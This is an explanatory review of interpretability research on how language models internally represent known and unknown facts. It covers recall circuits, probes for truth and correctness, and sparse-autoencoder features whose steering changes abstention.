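# How language models internally represent what they know and do not know

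## What it means for a model to represent what it knows

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues, and it answers a question by continuing the text after it. It can therefore produce a fluent answer even when it never learned the correct one. Researchers call a fluent, confident answer that is false or made up a *hallucination*. Some researchers look for the origins of hallucinations in the numbers the network computes while producing an answer, because missing knowledge can be detectable in those numbers even when the answer shows no sign of it.

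In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues asked a model from Google's open Gemma 2 family "When was the player LeBron James born?" and "When was the player Wilson Brown born?" James is a famous basketball player, and Brown is made up. The model declined to answer the question about Brown, although a date would have fit either question equally well.

Inside the model, the two names differ at least in the facts they bring up. James's name brings up basketball and a birth year, while Brown's brings up nothing in particular. That difference alone would not produce a refusal, because something later in the network has to react to the missing facts. The model might therefore also hold something more general, such as a mark that it recognises the name or an estimate of whether its answer will be right. In the weak sense, a model "represents" any of this if its internal numbers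 differ systematically from case to case. In the strong sense, later computation must also use that difference. Much of the disagreement in this field comes from treating evidence for the weak sense as evidence for the strong one.

### How a model recalls a fact

A model first cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The name "Pietro Mennea", for example, can become "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The model turns each token into a list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises. The list for one token at one layer is that token's *hidden state*, also called its activations. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so it computes 480 hidden states for a ten-token question.

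Every layer has two parts. The attention part consists of many *heads*, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The other part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), transforms each token's numbers separately. Both add their output to what is already there:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is called the *residual stream*. Because each layer adds to it, layer 30 can still use information that layer 5 added. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at the final token into probabilities for the next token.

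Language models recall facts in roughly two steps. Early layers gather facts about a person or thing at the last token of its name, and later attention heads move the requested fact to the position where the answer begins. The best-known evidence comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), which tested GPT-2 XL and the larger GPT-J on about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by".

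To see what the hidden state at the end of a name contained, they converted it into its 50 most probable tokens and checked how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In the upper layers the share came close to half. Switching off a run of early MLP layers in GPT-2 cut it by about 88 per cent, against less than 30 per cent for attention. They then blocked the final position from reading the name in the middle and upper layers, and the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60 per cent. In 68 per cent of GPT-2's prompts, at least one attention layer had the eventual answer as the top token in its output. (Geva and colleagues count three steps, because the relation, "is owned by", also has to reach the final position, and it gets there before the fact does.)

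A narrower study by Google DeepMind tested how Pythia 2.8B, a small research model, recalls the sports played by 1,500 athletes. The first two layers combined the tokens of each name, and by layer 6 the researchers could read the sport from the name's final token with about 90 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell only slightly when they gave the model the name without a question. The lookup apparently starts whenever a name appears, so a model could register a name as familiar or unfamiliar before anyone asks about it.

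Where the facts enter depends on the model. Ferrando and colleagues found a similar circuit in Gemma 2, but *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports that in models built on Alibaba's Qwen, early attention contributes more than early MLPs. A bigger limitation is that Geva and colleagues kept only prompts that the model completed correctly, so their account of familiar names like LeBron James leaves open what happens with an unfamiliar one like Wilson Brown.

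### Tools for reading and changing hidden states

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's hidden states. It usually multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability. Training the probe does not change the model. To train a probe to predict whether the model's answers are correct, a researcher collects many questions, saves the hidden state just before each answer, marks each answer right or wrong, and fits the weights. The researcher then tests the probe on questions that were not used to fit the weights.

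Papers mostly report the outcome as an *AUROC*, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three right answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three wrong answers 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Of the nine possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the probe scores the right answer higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Halving every score would not change the AUROC, because it measures only ranking. It does not show whether a score of 0.9 means a 90 per cent chance of being right.

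Probes need labels: someone has to decide in advance what to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* does without them. It is a second network, which learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

hidden state ≈ constant + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each d is a direction in the dictionary, and each a is how strongly that direction is active. Training penalises both poor reconstruction and the number of active directions, so nearly all the a's are zero for any given token. The directions often fire on a recognisable kind of input, and researchers then call them *features* (some papers use "latents"). Ferrando and colleagues found some features that fire on known names and others that fire on unknown names.

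The remaining tools, steering and ablation, intervene on the model. *Steering* adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden states during a run to see how behaviour changes. *Ablation* removes a layer's output, as in the experiments on GPT-2, or a single direction, which researchers can delete from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream. Interventions need controls too. Ferrando and colleagues steered by adding vectors about twice the size of the residual stream, which could plausibly disturb the output whatever their direction, so they compared the effect with that of ten random features.

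A successful probe shows only that information is present in a hidden state, so researchers need interventions to test whether the model uses it. A hidden state holds a great deal about the text so far, and a classifier will use any part of it that correlates with the label, including parts that no later layer reads. A probe that separates James from Brown might be detecting how often the two names occur in print. Google DeepMind's researchers note that a probe trained on the athletes' hidden states would find the sport quickly, but that they would still have to overwrite what it reads, and see the output change, to show that the model relies on it. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes a case where the model seems not to use the information. Hidden states carried a clear sign that an ongoing computation was working from corrupted input, but the layers that produced the answer did not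 use it.

### Four signals that are easy to confuse

Papers in this area speak loosely of models "knowing what they know", and they measure at least four different things under that name.

| Signal | What it is a sign of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | A statement is true, whoever wrote it | "LeBron James plays basketball" against "LeBron James plays baseball" |
| Correctness | The model's coming answer will be right | The moment before the model outputs a birth year for James, when that year may be right or off by one |
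| Familiarity | The model recognises a name | "LeBron James" against "Wilson Brown", with no question attached |
| Answerability | The question has an available answer | "When was LeBron James born?" against "What will LeBron James dream about tonight?" |

The signals often agree, so they are easy to mix up, but each can occur without the others. A model can recognise James and still get the year wrong, or be right about someone it has never come across. Google DeepMind's researchers worried about such correct guesses when they selected athletes, because a model guessing at random among three sports would get about 333 of a thousand unknown players right. Whether a question is answerable depends on the question rather than on the model's memory. The test set in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) mixes ordinary questions with ones nobody can answer. *Do Large Language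 Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) includes a version in which the information is missing from the prompt, which contains a document with one value redacted and a question asking for that value.

None of the four signals detects lying. A model that invents a birthday for Brown is wrong whether or not its hidden states represent the name as unknown, though if they do, better use of that information might have prevented the error. To lie, the model would have to give the false answer because it is false, in order to mislead. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, therefore list non-deceptiveness as a separate part of honesty, alongside truthfulness, calibration and self-knowledge. Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 paper on true and false statements uses "lying" more loosely in its title.

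### From trained self-prediction to stated self-knowledge

Much of the later work built on a study by Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They trained models to predict "P(IK)", the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. They started with *base models*, which are trained only to predict text and haven't had the further training that turns one into a *chat model*. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers from the model and calculated the share that were correct. They then added an extra output at the last token of the question and trained it, together with the rest of the network, to predict that share.

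The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. The estimated probability of knowing the answer also changed with context. When the question was which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the estimate rose from 18 per cent to 78 per cent after the researchers placed a Wikipedia article containing the answer before the question. Training on trivia alone transferred unevenly to other tasks, with an AUROC of 0.928 on arithmetic but 0.606 on LAMBADA, a test of supplying the last word of a passage.

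Such a predictor may learn which questions are hard for everyone, and little about its own model. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different data, using trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only A could answer and 0.408 on those only B could answer. Model B's average was 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. The score therefore reflects something specific to the model, but a gap of about six percentage points leaves plenty of room for the influence of general difficulty. Because training the predictor altered the whole network, the result shows that a model can learn to predict its own success, but not that its hidden states already contained the prediction before that training.

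Another way to study what a model knows about its own knowledge is to ask it. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, put trivia questions to commercial models and asked in a separate conversation whether the model knew the answer. GPT 5.2 said "yes" 93 per cent of the time and was wrong on 12 per cent of those questions. The "no" answers were far less informative. GPT 5.2 correctly answered 54 per cent of the questions it had said it did not know, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered 82 per cent of its own. A model that gets nine in ten questions right can seem to know itself well by always saying "yes", so simple rates of agreement between what models say they know and what they get right overstate the self-knowledge of strong models.

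Models also differ widely in how often they *abstain*, or decline to answer because they lack knowledge. In August 2026 Şenol and colleagues gave 14 models, with extended reasoning switched off, 3,000 questions about invented entities, events after the models' training, obscure facts and redacted values. GPT-4o mini declined or hedged on 28 per cent of the questions and Claude 4.5 Haiku on 86 per cent. These figures are rough, because the automatic scoring undercounted such responses by about 14 percentage points in a sample that people checked.

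What a model states about its knowledge can be a poor guide to what its hidden states contain. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two on the same answers in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*. They had Qwen3-14B write a confidence from 1 to 100 with each answer, and trained a probe on the hidden state just before the answer. Their main measure was calibration error, the average gap between confidence and the share of answers that are right. On questions about named entities, from a dataset not used to train the probe, the error was 0.529 for the written confidence and 0.014 for the probe. The comparison is a little unequal, because the probe was trained on 10,000 trivia questions with marked answers, while the model had no such help with its written confidence. The probe can also rate a wrong answer as likely to be right. When asked for the first UK city to be a European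 City of Culture, the model answered York with a confidence of 85, and the probe gave York 66.5 per cent. The correct answer is Glasgow. The probe was also much better at identifying which questions the model could answer than at picking the right one from several answers to the same question, where its AUROC was only 0.65.

A model's hidden states do not always contain much more information about whether its answer is correct than its output does. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that, for Gemma 3 27B on multiple-choice questions, predicting correctness from the hidden state just before the answer gave an AUROC of 0.59. The model's calibrated answer probabilities did about as well, at 0.62.

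## Reading truth and correctness from hidden states

The probes in the previous section predict correctness. Other researchers look for a truth signal by giving a model finished statements, both true and false, and training a probe to tell them apart.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, did this with 6,084 statements on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and general science. For most topics they took facts from tables, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and made false versions by swapping in a value from another row, such as 34. They gave each statement to OPT-6.7b and LLaMA 2 7b, two open models from Meta, and saved the hidden state at the last token. They then trained a small neural network on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by learning facts about the test topic.

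Across topics, the probe classified an average of 71 per cent of statements correctly for OPT (at layer 20) and 83 per cent for LLaMA 2 (at layer 16), where guessing would give 50 per cent. Each figure comes from the best of five layers. For LLaMA 2, accuracy ranged from 92 per cent on cities to 69 per cent on chemical elements. Azaria and Mitchell suspect that the training text contained more about cities. If so, the low scores partly reflect facts the model never learned.

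Other methods did much worse on OPT. Showing it a few labelled examples and then asking about a new statement gave about 54 per cent accuracy. Comparing the statement's probability after "It is true that" and after "It is false that" gave 56 per cent. A sentence's probability depends heavily on its length and on how common its words are. For example, OPT gave "The Earth is flat" about 18,000 times the probability of "The world is round and rotates". The probe scored the first sentence 0.03 and the second 0.62.

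The probe was less accurate on sentences that OPT wrote itself. Azaria and Mitchell had OPT generate 245 factual sentences, which three people checked. The probe's accuracy was between 56 and 64 per cent, depending on the layer, because it labelled about 70 per cent of the sentences true when fewer than half were. Raising the threshold for "true" from 0.5 to about 0.88 increased the best layer's accuracy to 71 per cent. GPT-4, given only the text, reached 84 per cent. A model's own mistakes are probably harder to detect because they are usually plausible, unlike an atomic number taken from a random row of a table.

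A model can write a sentence that its own hidden states mark as false because, as Azaria and Mitchell point out, it commits to one token at a time. A truth signal at the end of the sentence comes too late to change the earlier words. For example, "smallest" is a likely word after "Pluto is the", but few true sentences begin with "Pluto is the smallest". GPT-4 continued that opening with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which made the sentence false.

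### What else a truth probe could detect

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt these probes on the larger LLaMA 30b and tested them on negated statements. Probes trained on the other topics correctly classified 81 to 83 per cent of the science statements, but only 37 to 41 per cent of the negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". When the researchers added the original science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated science statements rose to between 53 and 60 per cent.

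A probe with no relevant information would score about 50 per cent, so one that scores 37 per cent labels most negated statements the wrong way round. That would happen if the probe responded to whether "earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together and ignored "doesn't". Levinstein and Herrmann list several properties that would have worked just as well on the original data, including "true and commonly believed" and "true and easily verified online", but they do not identify what the probe detects. Better training data could rule out some of these properties, but researchers can only label statements whose truth they are sure of, and those tend to be widely believed and easy to check.

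Levinstein and Herrmann also object to treating a probe's output as the model's own degree of belief. Suppose someone forecasts share prices by reversing the tips of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but he doesn't believe them or act on them. A probe is likewise trained to match the labels, regardless of how the model uses the same information.

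Removing the labels did not help. Levinstein and Herrmann tested contrast-consistent search, a 2022 method that trains a probe on pairs of statements, each with its negation. If p⁺ is the probe's output for the plain statement and p⁻ its output for the negated one, training tries to minimise

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term pushes the two outputs to add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its denial should. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to every statement. But a probe can satisfy both terms perfectly by giving 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it. At two of the three layers the probes did almost exactly this, although the researchers had normalised the hidden states to prevent it. Accuracy at those layers was 55 to 57 per cent.

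Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, see a different fault in these probes, which is that they have only two classes. Let K be what the model learned in training. A statement counts as true for the model if K supports it strongly enough, and as false if K supports its denial strongly enough. If K supports neither, the model has no information either way. A two-class probe assumes that

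P(statement given K) = 1 − P(denial given K)

so it has to treat a lack of support for a statement as support for its denial.

They therefore trained a probe with a third class, "neither", using statements about invented things as examples, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." The true and false statements covered the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words, and each set included negations. The probe also used every token instead of only the last, because "The city of Riga is in Latvia" has no truth value until the word "Latvia". Across 16 models of roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, it classified statements more accurately than the two-class probes and transferred better between subjects. The two-class probes often confidently classified statements about invented things as true or false, even when the researchers allowed them to abstain.

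The directions for "true" and "false" were not opposites. Their effective number of dimensions was 1.93 out of a possible 2, whereas it would be close to 1 if they lay on a single line. Steering along the "true" direction changed the probability of the correct word more than that of a random word, which is some evidence that the models use this information.

The probe may still be identifying the third class by unfamiliarity, since every "neither" statement contains invented names that the model has never seen. Real but obscure cities would be a better test, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad agree that their invented examples need checking against natural ones. They also trained their probe on negated statements, so they did not repeat Levinstein and Herrmann's hardest test, which applied a probe to negated statements after training it without any.

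### Predicting correctness from the question alone

A correctness probe can work before there is any statement to judge. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, took the hidden state at the last token of a question, before the model had produced anything. They averaged these states over the questions the model went on to answer correctly, and separately over those it got wrong. The difference between the two averages is a direction, w:

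w = average state (right answers) − average state (wrong answers)

A new question's score is how far its hidden state lies along the direction w, measured from the midpoint between the two averages. This method leaves the model unchanged, whereas Kadavath and colleagues trained the whole network to predict its own success.

They tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They learned the direction from general trivia questions (TriviaQA) and applied it to five other sets of questions. For comparison, they asked each model for a confidence score and trained a text-only predictor, whose input was a numerical summary of the question from a separate OpenAI model. The table gives the range of AUROC across the six models.

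| Test questions | Hidden-state direction | Text-only predictor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
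| School maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

Training on 160 trivia questions gave a usable direction, and training on 2,560 worked as well as training on all 48,540. The direction worked best somewhere between the middle and the last layer. It failed mainly on word problems, where it did little better than guessing. A direction learned from word problems predicted success on them reasonably well, so the hidden states contained some information that the trivia direction missed. The directions learned from the smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to one another, which suggests that some of them captured quirks of a single dataset.

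Some models answered "I don't know" although the prompt asked for an answer in a fixed format. Those questions had the lowest scores of all, lower than questions the models attempted and got wrong. The researchers had counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when they computed the direction, so some of this link was built in, but that does not explain why these questions scored lower than other errors. They suggest that the direction measures something like confidence. Mistral 7B's highest-scoring correct answers included the birth years of Darwin and Einstein, and one of its highest-scoring errors put A. A. Milne's birth in 1892 instead of 1882. (Ferrando and colleagues found sparse autoencoder features in Gemma that also separate questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong.)

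The same approach works for code. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) predicted whether Qwen3-4B's first attempt at each of 444 programming tasks would pass its tests. The AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for a predictor that used only the length of the prompt.

### Wrong answers that look like right ones

A probe that predicts correctness might actually be detecting whether the model is recalling something about the subject. Recall usually produces right answers, but not always. A model may wrongly complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because Obama has strong links to Chicago. If it completes the same sentence about an unknown Brenda Johnston with "Portland", it is guessing, because it has nothing to recall.

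Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, separated these two kinds of error in LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral 7B, using 12,293 factual prompts. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention from the later tokens to the subject's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They called the error *associated*, as with Obama and Chicago, if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and *unassociated* otherwise.

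They then trained probes to separate each kind of error from correct answers. For LLaMA, the best probe used the hidden state at the last token and had an AUROC of 0.93 on unassociated errors and 0.69 on associated ones. The AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for a probe on the name's hidden state, and from 0.92 to 0.58 for a probe on the attention paid to the name. The probability that LLaMA gave its own answer did no better than chance on associated errors (0.49).

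Some of this similarity follows from the sorting, because an error counts as associated only if it depends on the name as much as a typical correct answer does. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this and offer a further check, in which they corrupted the hidden states at the name or at the last token. This strongly affected correct answers and associated errors, and affected the other errors much less. The check is not fully independent of the sorting, since an answer that depends on the name should also be sensitive to corrupting the states at the name.

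Their fine-tuning experiment is more convincing. They trained LLaMA to decline prompts that had led to unassociated errors while keeping its correct answers. On new prompts, it declined 82 per cent of those that had led to unassociated errors but only 28 per cent of those that had led to associated errors. It declined prompts it had previously answered correctly at almost the same rate as the latter, 29.5 per cent.

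A probe can miss most associated errors and still have a high overall AUROC, because they made up only 16 per cent of LLaMA's mistakes. They matter more for subjects people commonly ask about, making up about 30 per cent of errors on the subjects with the most Wikipedia views and about 1 per cent on the least viewed. Claude 3.5 Haiku can fail in a similar way when a familiar name leads it to answer without the relevant fact.

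Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, found that the information a probe relies on also differs between popular and rare subjects. They used 12 models and four question sets, and probed the hidden states after the model had written its answer. They blocked attention to the key words in each question, such as "capital" and "South Carolina" in "What is the capital of South Carolina?", and checked whether the probe's classification of the answer changed. For some answers it flipped, and for others it hardly changed. When they removed the question entirely and ran the model on the answer alone, the classifications in the first group again changed far more than those in the second. The first group mostly concerned popular subjects, which the models also answered more accurately, while the second mostly concerned rare ones.

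The result for popular subjects fits Cheang and colleagues' account, in which the probe detects information recalled about the subject. The result for rare subjects is harder to interpret as the probe detecting truth. An answer such as "Columbia" is neither true nor false without a question, so if the probe gives the same verdict when the question is removed, it is probably detecting something else, such as how the model's guesses tend to differ from its other answers. Such a signal can still help catch errors. For Llama-3-8B on one set of search-engine questions, Luo and colleagues raised the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.75 by training a separate probe for each group.

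### How much the question gives away

A correctness probe could also succeed by recognising hard questions. Kadavath and colleagues tested for this with two models. Another test is to compare the probe with a predictor that is given only the text of the question and trained on the same record of right and wrong answers.

The text-only predictor in the table above is one such comparison. It beat the hidden-state direction for five of the six models on general trivia, where both methods were trained, but did worse on most of the other datasets. For Mistral 7B, it scored 0.85 on trivia and 0.71 on cities, while the direction scored 0.80 and 0.88. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the text-only predictor had learned which trivia topics are hard for the model, and that the hidden states contain more general information. The reversal on cities supports this conclusion, but a high AUROC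 on a single dataset would not have revealed the difference.

In some models, probing the hidden states predicts correctness almost no better than using the question's text alone. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared probes with the best of four text-only predictors, which used features such as the question's wording, length, subject area and intended difficulty. On 784 questions, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate at predicting correctness. On obscure facts from before the model's training cutoff, it was 2.5 points less accurate, a difference within the noise. Probes had a larger advantage in predicting whether the model would decline or give a wrong answer, at 7.4 points for Qwen and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. Kazei's explanation is that declining is the model's own behavior, so its hidden states must encode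 it at some point, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside the model.

On two public question sets, PopQA and TriviaQA, the hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B improved the prediction of correctness by 25 and 21 points, compared with 4 and 10 for Qwen3-1.7B. Most of Llama's gain remained when Kazei left out the questions the model had declined to answer. A Llama probe fitted to one question set also kept 81 per cent of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome when Kazei applied it to the other sets, while Qwen's and Gemma's probes lost their advantage. Model size does not seem to explain the difference, because the larger Qwen3-4B gained only 6 points on PopQA. Kazei suspects the cause is a stage in Llama 3's training that taught it to decline questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of that stage from the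 other differences between the model families.

Another way to rule out difficulty is to compare a right and a wrong answer to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) did this with Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs each token through the same 48 layers four times. The model had to decide whether a statement follows from a few facts and rules. The probe used the hidden states over the question and the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, and was applied only to attempts where the model had not yet stated an answer.

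The hidden states initially gave an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens the model had produced. Kirin then wrote 1,164 new questions and gave the comparison predictor six facts about each one, including the length of the proof it needed. That predictor reached 0.681, and the hidden states alone reached 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, but the 95 per cent interval for the improvement (−0.006 to 0.109) included zero.

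The probe detected more than the difficulty of a question, however. In 73 pairs of attempts at the same question, one right and one wrong, it scored the right one higher 74 per cent of the time, mostly because it picked out attempts in which the model would soon settle on a wrong answer. A simple classifier that counted words in the same 48 tokens did just as well, at 75 per cent, so much of what the probe found was already in the model's visible text.

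## Features that mark an entity as known or unknown

Unlike the probes above, the features that Ferrando and colleagues found for known and unknown names came from sparse autoencoders, which had learned them from ordinary text. The researchers needed labels only to choose among these features. The ones they found indicate whether a name is familiar to the model.

### How the search worked

The dataset contained 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a free database of facts. The base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B completed sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". A name counted as *known* if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as *unknown* if it got them all wrong. Names in between were discarded. Some labels are probably wrong, because a model can guess a fact correctly, or have learned facts about a film that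 the test left out.

For each feature, they checked how often it was active at the last token of a name, and calculated a *separation score*:

unknown score = share of unknown names on which it fires − share of known names on which it fires

The known score reverses the order of the subtraction. A feature that fires on every name scores 0 on both. One that fires on every unknown name and no known name has an unknown score of 1.

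A feature could score well on players and still be useless for cities, so Ferrando and colleagues ranked features by their lowest score across the four types and picked the top one. The numbers below are made up to illustrate the rule.

| | Players | Films | Cities | Songs | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Feature B | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

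Feature A has the higher average (0.46 against 0.40), but the rule selects B because A hardly works on cities. The selection also excludes any feature that fired on more than 2 per cent of random tokens.

The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The top known-entity feature is at layer 13 and the top unknown-entity feature is at layer 15. The unknown-entity feature fires on "Michael Joordan", the movie "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". Neither feature perfectly separates known names from unknown ones. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested both on 800 names not used to select them, and found an AUROC of 0.874 for the known-entity feature and 0.745 for the unknown-entity feature.

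Ferrando and colleagues also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity feature fired on 53 per cent of the titles and the known-entity feature on 6 per cent. The figures were 55 and 22 per cent for Gemma 2 9B, and 76 and 13 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. The unknown-entity feature therefore fired more often in all three models, as it should for unfamiliar songs, but in the Gemma models it missed nearly half of them.

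On a large sample of web text, the correlation between a feature's activity and the token's predicted probability did not exceed 0.07 in any of the three models. This suggests that the features don't only measure how surprising a token is, even though unfamiliar names tend to contain improbable tokens.

### Steering the chat model

Ferrando and colleagues ran their main test on the chat version of Gemma 2 because Google trained it partly on examples of declining questions, while the base model had no such training. They asked it 100 questions about unknown names and counted an answer as an abstention if it contained a stock phrase such as "I don't have access to real-time information". They then added a feature's direction to the hidden states at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message.

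In Gemma 2 2B, steering with the unknown-entity feature raised abstention to nearly 100 per cent for all four types of name. Steering with the known-entity feature lowered abstention slightly, and removing the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights lowered it greatly.

Adding these features also changed individual answers. With the unknown-entity feature added, the model declined to give LeBron James's birthplace, which it had correctly given as Akron, Ohio, without the feature. With the known-entity feature added, it said that Wilson Brown, an invented person, was a professional baseball player born on August 1, 1994.

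The steering vectors were about twice the size of the residual stream, as were those in the random-feature comparison. The effect did not grow steadily with steering strength. The unsteered model made up an answer (Berlin) when asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born. The steered model declined to answer at strengths of 200 and 300, but at 500, which is within the range used for the main test, it called him a professional soccer player. At 1,200, its reply began with a fragment of nonsense.

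The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, steering with the known-entity feature did not reduce abstention.

The sparse autoencoders learned these features from the base model, which had no chat training, so the features are more likely to concern the name. A feature learned from the chat model might simply mark that the model is about to decline to answer. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that chat training connected an existing familiarity signal to a new behaviour. This conclusion depends on how much the steering results show about the model's normal operation, which later work has questioned.

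### From the name to the answer

Ferrando and colleagues propose that the features act on attention. In Gemma 2 2B, some of the heads that retrieve facts from the name are in layers 18 and 20. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, they retrieve "NBA", "Clippers" and "Raptors". These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention to the name even when the name was well known, and steering with the known-entity feature increased it.

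These effects appeared at no more than a quarter of the strength used to change abstention. The known-entity feature raised attention significantly more than each of ten random features did in both Gemma models, and more than seven of the ten did in Llama. The unknown-entity feature lowered attention more than nine of the ten random features did in Gemma 2 2B and more than all ten did in Llama, but in Gemma 2 9B its effect was larger than that of only one.

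Reduced attention would explain why no fact reaches the answer, but not why the model then declines instead of guessing. A circuit that Anthropic traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku is one possible explanation for the refusal.

Steering with these features also slightly changed how the model scored answers about its own knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues asked the model "Are you sure you know the movie…? Answer yes or no" and compared its scores for "Yes" and "No". "Yes" scored higher even for unknown names. Steering with the unknown-entity feature narrowed the lead of "Yes" for known names, and steering with the known-entity feature slightly widened it for unknown ones.

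Their signal for whether an answer would be correct came from a separate feature in the older Gemma 2B chat model. They set aside the questions the model declined, then looked at a token just before the answer for features that were more active when the answer was wrong than when it was right. The best feature predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it is active on statements of missing information, such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation". Unlike the name features, which respond only to the name, it can draw on the whole question.

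### The same features at normal strength

Strongly steering a feature can change behaviour through parts of the network that the feature does not normally affect. Che and Li examined this possibility with the same two features in Gemma 2 2B. They first reproduced the original effect. Strong steering with the unknown-entity feature raised abstention on 400 questions from 33 to 79 per cent.

They then changed the feature only at the last token of the name. Setting it near the top of its normal range raised abstention by 1.5 percentage points, which is within the noise. Setting it to the much higher value that the original steering reaches raised abstention by 12 points, still well below the original method's 46, presumably because that method also changes later tokens.

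Another test paired 148 questions about known names with similar questions about unknown ones. The model declined to answer questions about unknown names 27.7 percentage points more often. Copying the unknown-entity feature's value from the unknown-name question into the known-name one reproduced 12 per cent of that difference, and copying in the other direction removed 7 per cent. For the known-entity feature, the figures were 5 and 20 per cent. None of the four effects was clearly different from zero.

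The known-entity feature also failed to explain why the model answers better when a question uses a familiar name. The model's accuracy was 11.2 points higher on questions like "What genre is Battlefield Play4Free?" than on the same questions with a rare alias ("BFP4F"). Copying the whole hidden state from the familiar-name questions into the alias questions recovered 10.6 points. Copying only the feature's value recovered nothing, so the feature alone does not carry the information in the hidden state that the model needs.

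The scope of the interventions may explain why these results seem to conflict with the large drop in abstention that Ferrando and colleagues found. They removed the unknown-entity direction from the weights, which affects every layer and token, while Che and Li changed one token at one layer. Che and Li also compared narrow and broad changes to a different direction, which controls refusals of instructions. Setting it to zero at one token lowered refusals by 5 points, while deleting it everywhere lowered them by 45. A test at one token can miss an influence spread over several tokens, and other parts of the network may compensate for the change.

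Che and Li also tested a broader direction, the difference between the average hidden states for known and unknown names. In Gemma, removing the unknown names' value along this direction eliminated 61 per cent of the difference in abstention, while copying that value into questions about known names reproduced 27 per cent. In Llama 3.1 8B, removal eliminated 7 per cent and copying reproduced 89 per cent. Familiarity information therefore seems to affect abstention in both models, but a single feature captures little of it.

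### Detecting an unknown name without acting on it

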